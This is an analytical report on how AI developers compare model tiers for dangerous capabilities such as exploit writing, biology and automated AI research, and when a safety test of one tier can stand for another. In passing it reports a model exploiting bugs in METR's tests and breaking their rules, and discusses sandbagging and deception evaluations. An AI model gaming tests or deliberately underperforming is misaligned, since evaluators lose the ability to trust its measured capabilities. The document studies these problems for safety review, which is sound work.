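Mythos 5 was somewhat better than Opus 4.8 in the first six rows, but it was ten times as likely to produce a working Firefox exploit. General benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how far apart two tiers are in a dangerous skill, and a reviewer has to test that skill directly.

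### Why long tasks separate tiers

The gaps are uneven partly because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and the model succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it finishes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Model with 98% success per step | Model with 90% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
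| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% |
| 30 | 55% | 4% |
| 100 | 13% | less than 0.01% |

The two models are hard to tell apart on a single step, but the better one finishes 30-step tasks 13 times as often. The task length that a model completes half the time is about 34 steps for the better model and between 6 and 7 for the weaker one. This length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so it is about five times as long for a model that makes a fifth as many errors.

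The same formula can convert the Claude 5.5 cyber scores into success rates per step. If each operation had 30 equally hard steps, Haiku's 3.3 percent completion rate would correspond to 89.3 percent success per step, Sonnet's 46.1 percent to 97.5 percent, and Opus's 67.6 percent to 98.7 percent. The real operations surely vary in length and difficulty, but the example shows that a gap of about nine percentage points per step could produce the whole difference between Haiku and Opus.

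OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses similar reasoning to help explain a threshold for biological risk. The company set the level of serious concern at a 30 percent success rate in predicting which proteins bind to a target. It chose this fairly high rate partly because "errors compound across steps" in laboratory work and one unreliable step can hold back a whole project.

Steps are often not independent. Models can notice a mistake and try again, which the formula ignores. If both models in the table repaired half of their errors, their success rates per step would rise to 99 and 95 percent, and they would finish a 30-step task 74 and 21 percent of the time, respectively. The stronger model would then be only about three and a half times as likely to finish as the weaker one. If only the stronger model could repair its errors, the gap would grow.

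Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a task may get every step wrong. If a model's 10 percent error rate came entirely from misunderstanding one task in ten, it would finish 90 percent of tasks, regardless of their length.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and one hard step can block an otherwise capable model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran GPT‑5.6 Sol through two simulated attacks on company networks. According to OpenAI, Sol completed the first, which has 32 steps, in 7 of 10 attempts, while the earlier GPT‑5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. Under the simple formula, those results imply a success rate per step of 98.9 percent for Sol and 95.1 percent for GPT‑5.5.

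A reviewer who extrapolated from Sol's success rate of 98.9 percent per step in the first simulation would have expected it to finish the second, which has only 23 steps, about 77 percent of the time. Sol didn't finish in any of its 10 attempts, and the furthest it got was step 21, which it reached 3 times. The institute considered the two simulations similar in overall difficulty, but the second had stronger defenses, including antivirus software on every machine.

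The capability gap between tiers can also widen when models have more time. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on two exploit-writing tests with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit. Opus 5's main weakness was in exploiting flaws, which may take particular skills as well as persistence, so time probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

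### Cyber scores in the Claude and GPT families

Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5 in June show how much the size of a gap depends on the scoring. In ExploitBench, the model receives a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that has a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The model then tries to build an attack. The test covers 41 flaws and awards up to 16 marks for progress, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker wants.

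The model gets less help in OSS-Fuzz, a test Anthropic built from about 830 starting points in open-source programs. The model has to find a flaw in a fully patched program without clues and exploit it as far as it can. A crash scores 0.2, and taking over the program's execution scores 1.0.

In the Firefox test, the model receives 50 crash categories from Firefox 147 and makes five attempts on each. It has to pick a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file. Anthropic removed the browser's process sandbox for this test, so a working exploit would not by itself be enough to break into a real user's computer.

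| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average marks out of 16 | 3.07 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 0 | 0 | 2 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any result | 31.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, best grade on any target | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 88.4% |

Mythos 5's average score on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, was about twice that of Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 completed 66 times as many exploits. Opus 4.8 also made partial progress on Firefox much more often than it finished, getting at least halfway in 68.8 percent of its attempts and finishing in 8.8 percent. Sonnet 5 got halfway in 13.2 percent of its Firefox attempts and never finished.

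Both measures matter for safety. Complete exploits are closer to the harm, but a model that scores zero could be close to success or far from it. A person with some skill might be able to finish an exploit that Opus 4.8 started, and the next version might need only a small improvement to finish one alone.

The ranking of tiers also has exceptions. Sonnet 5 reached 0.8 on two OSS-Fuzz targets, higher than any Opus 4.8 score, although Opus 4.8 got some result on more targets. On CyberGym, where models try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, Sonnet 5 succeeded 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 78.1 percent for Opus 4.8.

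OpenAI tested all three GPT‑5.6 models on 63 hard capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a program or decode something to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI gave each model a Linux computer with common hacking tools. Sol solved 96.7 percent. Terra scored between GPT‑5.5 and Sol, and Luna scored between GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5. All three exceeded the level that OpenAI treats as an indication of High cyber capability.

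These results probably understate Sol's lead, because a model that solves nearly everything has little room to score higher. The comparison with older models is biased in a different way, because OpenAI chose tasks that GPT‑5.3 Codex had rarely solved, and similar models may share its weaknesses.

ExploitGym has more room to separate the strongest models. Its 869 challenges cover ordinary programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. In each one, the model receives a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must produce an exploit that runs unauthorized code. Partial progress earns no credit. OpenAI found the same order as before, with Sol scoring highest, Terra close to GPT‑5.5 and Luna close to GPT‑5.4. OpenAI reports that the GPT‑5.6 models did only slightly better than earlier generations on CVE-Bench, where models attack web applications without seeing the source code.

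Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute ran the outside cyber tests in OpenAI's card, but they tested only Sol. The lower tiers therefore have the least independent evidence, and reviewers often have to infer how those tiers rank from the company's own comparisons.

### AI research and biology

Companies also test whether a model could speed up AI development. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 research tasks and compared its results with those of two higher-tier models. The last column shows how long Anthropic thinks a person would need to reach a given score.

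| Task | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Equivalent human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a low-level program run faster | 284.52× | 371.75× | 430.93× | 200× is 8 hours, 300× is 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.80 | 4.78 | 4.51 | Below 5.3 is 40 hours |
| Speed up language-model training | 26.49× | 50.67× | 69.61× | Above 4× is 4 to 8 hours |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.94 | 24.73 | 29.55 | Above 12 is 4 hours |
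| Write a compiler for a new language (complex tests passed) | 76.1% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 90% is 40 hours |

Mythos 5 came first on every task, but its lead varied. It sped up language-model training 2.6 times as much as Sonnet 5 did, while its advantage on the low-level program was about 1.5 times. Sonnet 5 missed the 40-hour mark on that program and on forecasting, while the other two models reached it on both. But Sonnet 5 beat Opus 4.7 at writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

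The table may exaggerate the typical gap between tiers. Anthropic left out tasks with a maximum score if they no longer separated recent models, so the comparison omits work that all three can do. The human-effort figures can also mislead, because reaching a score that would take a person 40 hours on one well-defined task is much easier than doing a researcher's job for a week.

In OpenAI's own tests, Sol and Terra were both better than GPT‑5.5 at finding bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix, speeding up the training of a small language model, and choosing data and methods to improve an existing model. Terra therefore kept at least part of the flagship's advance over GPT‑5.5, although OpenAI placed both models below its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

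Knowledge tests separate tiers much less than exploit writing does. The Virology Capabilities Test asks for help with laboratory problems and includes images. Anthropic reports scores of 0.45 for Sonnet 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8, 0.50 for Opus 4.7 and 0.56 for Mythos 5. Human experts averaged 0.221. Sonnet 5 scored 80 percent as high as Mythos 5 in virology, but produced none of the complete exploits that Mythos 5 did. On some biology tests, a smaller model beats a larger one.

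These virology scores show that a lower tier can have expert-level knowledge while being far from the flagship in other dangerous skills. A safety reviewer who finds that a small model is weak at hacking should not assume it is also weak in biology. The scores don't show that Sonnet 5 could help someone carry out a biological attack nearly as well as Mythos 5 could, because answering a question about a failed experiment is one step in a much longer process.

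### How reasoning effort blurs the order

All these scores depend on the reasoning effort setting, so OpenAI plots score against effort in its GPT‑5.6 card instead of giving one number for each model. For the exploit-writing tests, the horizontal axis is the number of output tokens. For the biology tests, OpenAI also estimates how long the answers would take and what they would cost.

Each tier's score usually rises with effort and then levels off, and the tiers' score ranges can overlap. Sol may be ahead of Terra whenever both use the same number of tokens, while Terra at high effort still beats Sol at low effort. Comparing those two scores could wrongly suggest that Terra is more capable. On ExploitGym, Sol led for a given number of output tokens.

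This happens, for example, with GPT‑6 Sol and Astra on office workflows. Different effort settings may also explain an odd result in the Claude 5.5 family. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, below the 70.6 percent reported for Sonnet 5.5 a couple of weeks later. We can't tell from these two scores alone whether Sonnet is better at these tasks or Anthropic let it think for longer.

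Comparing the models by cost can change the order again. On short prompts, Haiku 5.5's tokens cost a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5's. For the same money, a customer could let Haiku think for much longer or have it attempt the task repeatedly. Equal token counts are useful for comparing the models themselves, but anyone with a limited budget, including an attacker, faces a choice closer to the equal-cost comparison.

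Extra effort cannot always make up for missing ability. On ExploitBench, Anthropic ran each model twice, once normally and once with a program that prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. Sonnet 5's average rose from 3.96 marks to 4.18 with the program, but it never produced a complete exploit in either run. More thinking can even lead to worse results, as it did for some models when OpenAI asked them to improve another AI model through further training. At higher effort, they focused too narrowly on the test.

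To estimate the most harm a tier could do, a reviewer should test it at several effort settings and use the best result, which may not come from the highest setting. To compare tiers fairly, the reviewer should also give each one the same limits on time and tools. Even then, OpenAI warns that its tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, because better prompts, longer runs or more training could improve the results.

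### How soon a cheap tier catches up

Low tiers improve quickly. One way to measure this is to find a test on which a cheaper model beats an older model from a higher tier, then count the time between their releases. The table includes two cases where the cheaper model still scored below the older one.

| Cheaper model | Older, higher-tier model | Time between releases | Test | Which did better |
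|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Terra, July 2026 | GPT‑5.5, April 2026 | About 3 months | Capture-the-flag tasks | Terra |
| GPT‑5.6 Luna, July 2026 | GPT‑5.5, April 2026 | About 3 months | Capture-the-flag tasks | GPT‑5.5 |
| GPT‑5.6 Luna, July 2026 | GPT‑5.5, April 2026 | About 3 months | HealthBench Professional | Luna |
| Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | Sonnet 5, June 2026 | 99 days | ExploitGym | Haiku 5.5 |
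| Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | Opus 5, July 2026 | Under 3 months | Automated tests on known biological weapons | Opus 5 |

The third row comes from a test of questions that clinicians might ask. Sol scored 60.5, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7, compared with 51.8 for GPT‑5.5. Luna, the cheapest GPT‑5.6 model, therefore beat the previous flagship and scored 4.8 points below Sol, the current one. OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, so Luna's lead over GPT‑5.5 is not simply the result of longer answers.

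Terra's result on the hacking tasks is more worrying because GPT‑5.5 was already capable at cyberattacks. In the spring, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT‑5.5 about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview in this area, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By July, OpenAI was selling Terra, a middle tier that beat GPT‑5.5 on at least one cyber test. This doesn't establish that Terra matched Mythos Preview overall, since OpenAI and the institute used different tests.

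Haiku 5.5's win over Sonnet 5 is easier to overread, because Sonnet 5 was a middle-tier model with no special cyber training. But Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 also achieved full code execution in 4 of 410 runs against known V8 flaws, or about 1 percent. Opus 4.8 had managed two complete exploits in at least 205 runs on what appears to be the same test, so its rate was no higher. The counts are too small for a precise comparison, but they suggest that on this measure Anthropic's cheapest model had roughly caught up with an Opus model that was on sale in June.

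A model that catches up on one task may still lag on others. Haiku 5.5 still completed only 3.3 percent of the multi-stage cyber operations. Anthropic estimates that Haiku 5.5's ability to help develop new biological weapons is above Sonnet 5's but below Opus 5's. It estimates that Sonnet 5.5's ability is similar to or below that of Opus 5, which came out about two months earlier.

The times in the table also depend on when companies choose to release models. Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 in October, but it might have had a small model as capable as Sonnet 5 before then. When the cheaper model does better, the interval between releases is the longest that catching up could have taken, and when it does worse, catching up took longer than that interval. On the hacking tasks, OpenAI needed at most about three months to match GPT‑5.5 with its middle tier, and longer with its lowest. This is broadly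 consistent with OpenAI's statement in July that Luna matched the frontier models of a year earlier.

Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA test compares models on many kinds of office work. It gives each model a chess-style rating based on which of two models did a job better. Business Today reports that on version 2 of the test, Opus 5.5 was rated 1,846 at its launch in September, while Fable 5.1, from the tier above, was rated 1,735. On the usual chess scale, a 111-point lead means winning about 65 percent of the time. The lower tier had overtaken the higher one on this test before Anthropic updated the higher tier in November.

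The smallest models have changed the most. When Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it promised "near-frontier performance" at a lower cost than Sonnet 4.5, released two weeks earlier. On the tests Anthropic used a year later, Haiku 4.5 scored 15.7 percent for computer use, and Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4 percent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, their scores were 0.0 and 39.2 percent. A company that had based its safeguards for the Haiku tier on what Haiku 4.5 could not do would have had to redo them for the next release.

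## When a test of one tier holds for another

Thorough safety tests are expensive. An uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, needs volunteers, and a realistic hacking test can run for days. Developers therefore run some tests on only one model and apply the results to others, a practice called carry-over.

The usual argument is that the strongest model does not reach a capability threshold and the smaller model is no stronger in the relevant field, so the smaller model does not reach the threshold either.

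A finding that a model falls short of a threshold, called a rule-out, also applies to weaker models. If a model does reach the threshold, that finding extends only to stronger models, so a flagship's result doesn't show whether a smaller model reaches it too.

| Finding | What follows for the other model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger model is below the threshold | The weaker model is below it too | GPT‑5.6 Sol and Critical cyber ability |
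| The stronger model reaches the threshold | Nothing, so the weaker model needs its own test | GPT‑5.6 Sol and High cyber ability |
| The weaker model reaches the threshold | The stronger model reaches it too | Sonnet 4.6 and known biological weapons |
| The weaker model is below the threshold | Nothing, so the stronger model needs its own test | GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5 Pro |

The second row shows why OpenAI could not simply pass Sol's High cybersecurity rating down to Terra and Luna. It gave all three models the hacking tasks it uses to judge High ability, and all three passed the threshold. The third row describes part of Anthropic's reasoning about Sonnet 5. Anthropic already treated Sonnet 4.6 as a CB‑1 model, able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Sonnet 5 is more capable overall, so Anthropic treats it the same way. Sonnet 4.6's rating was itself a precaution, so this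 part of the reasoning rests on a cautious assumption rather than a measured result.

Both models must also be judged against the same threshold, and thresholds change. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) set the level of concern at 50 percent for predicting which proteins bind. By July, OpenAI had lowered it to 30 percent. Over the same period, it raised the threshold for a DNA design test from an 80 percent to a 90 percent win rate against a standard tool. A reviewer who reuses an older rule-out should check that it still holds under the current thresholds.

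### How Sol's result covered Terra and Luna

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working exploits of every severity without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

To see whether Sol could do this, OpenAI used an internal test called VulnLMP. Sol received a large computing budget, the source code of widely used software (including browsers), and tools for pursuing many lines of investigation at once over long periods. A crash counted only as a lead. Stronger findings had to be reproducible, with proof from a separate checking system.

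Sol ran investigations lasting several days and, in its best runs, gained some control over a program's memory or execution. It got further on one memory flaw than GPT‑5.5, which could only use the flaw to crash the program. But Sol never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was Sol's judgment about which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control.

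OpenAI ran this test only on Sol. It applied the rule-out to Terra and Luna as well because they are smaller and scored lower on proxies such as its capture-the-flag tasks. A proxy is a test that takes fewer resources to run and is used in place of the one a reviewer cares about.

Sol led on both the capture-the-flag tasks and ExploitGym, which is good evidence that it is the strongest of the three at hacking. But neither test directly measures the ability that limited Sol in VulnLMP, which was choosing among hundreds of doubtful leads. A capture-the-flag task has a solution that someone designed, and ExploitGym gives the model a flaw that is known to matter. Still, it would be surprising if Terra or Luna were better than Sol at choosing leads while being worse at the related skills, so it seems sound to infer from Sol's result that the smaller tiers would do no better.

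OpenAI's conclusion that Sol itself does not reach Critical is less secure. OpenAI limits it to "the conditions tested" and warns that benchmarks cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi thought, based on OpenAI's description, that Sol had come reasonably close to a full exploit and that OpenAI's definition of Critical set the bar a little too high.

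If someone later got Sol to reach the Critical threshold with better tools, the basis for ruling out Critical for Terra and Luna would also fail. They would not automatically become Critical, but nobody would know whether they were, since OpenAI has published no VulnLMP result for either. Carrying over Sol's result saves two tests but makes the rule-outs for all three models depend on one test.

The method also stops working once a flagship reaches the threshold. CoinGape reported that both GPT‑6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI can't use either one to show that a lower tier is below Critical. A lower-tier model in that family would need its own test, or a comparison with another model that OpenAI has found to be below Critical.

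### How Mythos 5 set the limit for Sonnet 5

Anthropic used the same reasoning for automated AI research. Its threshold concerns models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 fell short because the company had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff, especially senior staff.

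Those are judgments about how a whole company works, and they require more than benchmark scores. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared the model with Mythos 5 on five automated research tasks, without surveying its staff again or calculating the capability index it uses to track progress. Mythos 5 did better on all five tasks, and Anthropic concluded that the Mythos 5 analysis "bounds the case for Sonnet 5".

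Mythos 5 won all five tasks, which is decent evidence that it is the better of the two models. If each task were a coin toss between equally good models, it would win all five only once in 32 tries.

It matters which model a reviewer chooses as the upper limit. Opus 4.7 also belongs to a higher tier than Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 beat it at writing a compiler. If Anthropic had relied on Opus 4.7, one result in five would have contradicted the premise that Sonnet 5 was no stronger.

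For the CB‑2 threshold, which covers new biological weapons, Anthropic made a looser comparison. It judged Sonnet 5 "comparable to" Opus 4.8 and repeated its conclusion that Opus 4.8 would give limited help to people who could not already develop such weapons. Comparable models can still differ somewhat in either direction, so the comparison supports this conclusion for Sonnet 5 only if Opus 4.8 was well short of the threshold. Gaps in the original evidence also carry over, and Anthropic repeated its uncertainty about how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

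Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 less because the model did not advance the frontier. For biological risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no uplift trials and no red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of a model. It also did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons.

Automated tests can show that Sonnet 5 scores below another model, but a reviewer then has to assume that the lower-scoring model would also be less useful to a person in a laboratory. That assumption is plausible, but usefulness depends on things that test scores capture poorly. For instance, the biosecurity group SecureBio found that GPT‑5.6 Sol had record scores on several expert-level tests but important weaknesses in judgment and communication.

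### What outside testers saw

Five outside organizations reported on the abilities or behavior of GPT‑5.6 before launch. OpenAI's summaries of their work cover only Sol.

| Tester | What it examined | Finding about Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience |
| Irregular | Hacking | On a par with GPT‑5.5 or slightly stronger |
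| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, sabotage of safety research, and how easily others can monitor the model | Stronger than GPT‑5.5 at hacking, with no confirmed sabotage unless testers began it |
| METR | Automated AI research | Would not fully automate AI research |
| Apollo Research | Deception, scheming and sabotage | No evidence of substantially higher risk than earlier models |

For hacking, biology and AI research, the results on Sol give a rough ceiling for Terra and Luna. The findings on sabotage and deception do not, because they concern what a model tends to do. A weaker model may be less able to deceive people, but that is no reason to think it will try less often, so each tier needs its own evidence about behavior.

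METR's work also shows that testing a flagship does not always produce a result that can be applied to the smaller models. METR normally estimates the length of software tasks that a model can finish. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules so often that METR did not consider the estimate robust, so it could not serve as a ceiling for the smaller models. METR based its conclusion about AI research on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI had shared.

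### When the untested product is the stronger one

GPT‑5.5 Pro is GPT‑5.5 with more computation per answer, so it should be at least as capable. OpenAI still treats GPT‑5.5's test results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra computation could change the risks or the safeguards needed.

Applying GPT‑5.5's test results to Pro is sound when GPT‑5.5 reaches a threshold. OpenAI rates GPT‑5.5 High in biology and cybersecurity, and those ratings also apply to Pro, the higher tier. But OpenAI also found GPT‑5.5 below Critical in cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement. Pro's higher rank doesn't support applying those two findings to it. They hold for Pro only if its extra computation adds less capability than GPT‑5.5 would have needed to reach each threshold.

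Where OpenAI tested both GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5 Pro, Pro's extra computation sometimes raised the score considerably. On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT‑5.4 Thinking scored 30.97 percent, GPT‑5.5 scored 32.32 percent and GPT‑5.5 Pro scored 39.26 percent. Switching from GPT‑5.5 to Pro raised the score about five times as much as moving from GPT‑5.4 Thinking to GPT‑5.5 did. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT‑5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80 percent when OpenAI disregarded refusals. Pro scored 81.67 percent, or 49 right answers, one more than it needed to match the baseline.

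thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, thought that using GPT‑5.5 as a proxy was fine in most cases. He objected that OpenAI had left GPT‑5.4 Pro out of the comparisons, which makes it impossible to tell how much of Pro's lead came from the new model and how much from the setting.

OpenAI's case for using GPT‑5.5's results as a proxy for Pro's is stronger for hacking than its general claim suggests. OpenAI had given GPT‑5.5 an unusually large computing budget in VulnLMP, so the model's failure to produce a full exploit there is some evidence about Pro as well. It did not run Pro on the capture-the-flag test because GPT‑5.5 had saturated it, scoring too near the maximum to improve much. That test also gave credit if any of 12 attempts succeeded, which imitates part of what Pro does. But a saturated test cannot show that Pro is no better than GPT‑5.5, and finding out would take a harder one.

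### Exceptions to the order of tiers

Whether a test of one tier holds for another depends on how the models rank in the field being tested, and a tier's name does not guarantee its rank. Two of the clearest mismatches between name and rank are in biology.

One example comes from a test by Dyno Therapeutics, which designs capsids, the protein shells of viruses, for gene therapy. Each model received 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus's shell and had to predict which ones would assemble properly. Anthropic ran the test under five conditions, with eight attempts per model in each. In one condition the model had only its own reasoning, and in another it could use ESM‑2, an existing AI model trained on proteins. In the other three it had to train a protein model itself, using different collections of data.

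Although the Opus models belong to a higher tier, Sonnet 5 beat both of them under most of these conditions. The exceptions were among the three conditions that required training a new model. Mythos 5 had its widest lead in two of those three, where the other models' scores dropped sharply. Anthropic interprets this to mean that Sonnet 5 does not yet use good scientific judgment when data may be misleading.

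For the CB‑2 comparison with Opus 4.8, this result rules out the simple claim that Sonnet 5 is no stronger than the Opus models at the biology CB‑2 concerns. It does not make Sonnet 5 the more dangerous model, because predicting whether a shell will assemble is one early step in designing a virus.

In another Dyno test, of RNA sequence design, Sonnet 5's best designs scored lower than the older Sonnet 4.6's and about as high as Opus 4.7's. A reviewer who saw only one of Dyno's two tests would rank the models differently depending on which test it was.

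The other exception comes from the GPT‑5.6 family. OpenAI reports that Terra scored 84.1 percent on the 60 laboratory questions, the highest of the three new models and above the 80 percent threshold. thezvi read the results as putting GPT‑5.5 and Terra over the threshold, and did not include Sol. If Sol did fall below it, a reviewer who had tested only Sol would have wrongly inferred that Terra did too.

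Terra's lead may be partly due to chance. With 60 questions, a score of 84 percent has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of nearly 5 points. Terra may also have come first partly because it refused more often. OpenAI counted refusals as right answers, to avoid underestimating a model that knows the answer but won't give it. This adjustment raised GPT‑5.4 Thinking's score from 65 percent to 83.8 percent.

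OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated, since even Terra scored lower than GPT‑5.5. The odd result did no harm because OpenAI had tested the whole family. When a company tests every tier and compares the best score with the threshold, it can rule out the family without assuming which tier is strongest. Companies should run cheap automated tests on every tier, and applying one tier's result to another is best kept for expensive tests.

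However, the best score in a family cannot show that every tier reaches a threshold. thezvi considered Luna substantially weaker than Sol and Terra in biology, so Luna's High rating there may reflect caution more than its own scores.

### When the scores themselves mislead

A test score depends on both a model's ability and elicitation, which is how well the testers bring that ability out. If testers elicit 95 percent of a small model's ability but only 70 percent of the flagship's, the small model may look stronger when it isn't. Testing the small model badly is more dangerous, because it will seem safely below the flagship, and a customer who gives it better tools may then find abilities that the comparison missed.

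In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 on a long task about obtaining and designing a virus, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Search limits on outside databases left Sonnet 5 without a useful tool in 3.33 percent of the trials. If the final score is a plain average, full marks in those trials instead of none would have raised it by about 0.03, enough to pass 0.80 and match Opus 4.7. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 had skipped detailed steps that earned marks, and it did not think the difference between the models meant much for CB‑1.

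The ranking of models working alone may change as well once they have a stronger model's work to follow. In the RNA test, Anthropic also gave each model more time and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, a stronger model. With this help, Sonnet 5 improved on every measure and performed about as well as Opus 4.8 did with the same help.

To avoid underestimating Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran the biological tests on several versions from its training, including one without the usual safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do, but it favors whichever model has more versions tested. The best of four equally good versions will score about one standard error above their average by chance, so a fair ranking requires testing the same number of versions of both models.

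A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If a flagship hid its abilities, reviewers would wrongly rule out a capability and apply that conclusion to the other tiers. Apollo Research gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not drop. That is reassuring about Sol on those questions, though Apollo also found that Sol often misunderstood what a test was for.

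A test can be too easy or too hard to show which of two models is better. GPT‑5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 of Irregular's shorter hacking challenges at least once, and neither solved any of the hardest challenges in another Irregular test. Anthropic's AI research tasks avoid part of this problem because most of them have no maximum score. Recent top models have passed nearly all the thresholds that Anthropic once used to rule out dangerous ability, but their scores on these tasks still differ clearly.

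### How many tasks it takes to establish an order

Suppose a company gives its flagship model and a smaller one the same 63 hacking tasks, the number in OpenAI's capture-the-flag set. The flagship solves 40 and the smaller model solves 34, but another 63 tasks of the same kind might have given a different result.

If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

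SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

| Flagship | Smaller model | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 63 (63.5%) | 34 of 63 (54.0%) | 9.5 points | 8.7 points | 1.1 |
| 60 of 63 (95.2%) | 34 of 63 (54.0%) | 41.3 points | 6.8 points | 6.0 |

Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as real. Scores of 40 and 34 out of 63 fall well short, because two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. With the smaller model at 34, the flagship would have to solve 45 tasks to reach two standard errors, and a score of 60 would leave almost no doubt that it was better. If the success rates stayed at 63.5 and 54.0 percent, the test would need about 212 tasks to reach the same threshold.

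On Irregular's test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT‑5.5 solved 11 of 205. Sol's success rate was nearly twice as high, but the difference is only 1.6 standard errors. Irregular described Sol as on a par with GPT‑5.5 or slightly stronger, which fits these results well.

The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, which wastes information when both models attempt the same tasks. A paired comparison uses only the tasks that exactly one model solved. If the flagship alone solved b tasks and the smaller model alone solved c, the difference between the models is roughly (b − c)/√(b + c) standard errors.

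With scores of 40 and 34, b − c is always 6, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks both models solved. If the flagship solved everything the smaller model did plus six more tasks, the result is 6/√6, or 2.4 standard errors. If they overlapped as little as possible, the flagship alone solved 29 tasks and the smaller model alone solved 23, so the result is 6/√52, or 0.8 standard errors. Outside reviewers can't make this calculation when companies publish only total scores.

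If c is 23, the smaller model solves 23 tasks that the flagship fails. It therefore has skills that the flagship lacks, and its lower total score does not make it safe to skip its tests. A reviewer should look at what those tasks have in common.

A flagship's test result can hold for a smaller model even without proof that the flagship is stronger. It is enough to show that the smaller model's lead, if it has one, is no larger than the gap between the flagship's score and the threshold. In the example with 40 and 34, the unpaired results are compatible with the smaller model being up to about 8 points better. That uncertainty would be harmless if the flagship had scored far below the threshold, but serious if it had scored just below it.

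### When the smaller tier comes out first

A new small model may have no flagship of its own generation to serve as a ceiling. Google, for example, released Gemini 3.8 Flash before Argon. A company in this position can give the small model the full test or rely on its tests of a larger, unreleased model. If it relies on the larger model, outsiders would have to take those results on trust.

A review can also rely on tests of an older flagship, but this is risky because cheap tiers improve quickly. Suppose OpenAI had released Terra a month before Sol and argued that Terra was below Critical because it had already ruled out Critical capability in GPT‑5.5. That argument assumes Terra was no stronger than GPT‑5.5, which is doubtful because Terra beat it on the capture-the-flag tasks. Sol's later result suggests that Terra was probably below Critical anyway, but the GPT‑5.5 result would not have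 been enough to show it.

If a company replaces its flagship with a stronger version, an old rule-out still holds for the smaller model, because that model is still no stronger than the flagship the company tested. Updating the smaller model weakens the rule-out, and the company has to compare the new version with the tested flagship before it can use the result again.

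## How company policies review and rate each tier

Each company decides how much testing a small model gets and sets out the rules in a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and lists capability thresholds among their common elements.

Anthropic has to publish a new risk analysis when a model is much more capable than the ones it has already analyzed. A new Haiku or Sonnet model will seldom meet this condition, because a larger Claude model has usually come out before it. OpenAI instead starts a review when a model might reach a fixed capability threshold, and its thresholds are the same for smaller models as for the flagship.

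### When Anthropic has to publish a risk analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use, including any that carry out large-scale research without human direction. Anthropic must present each model's test results and safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

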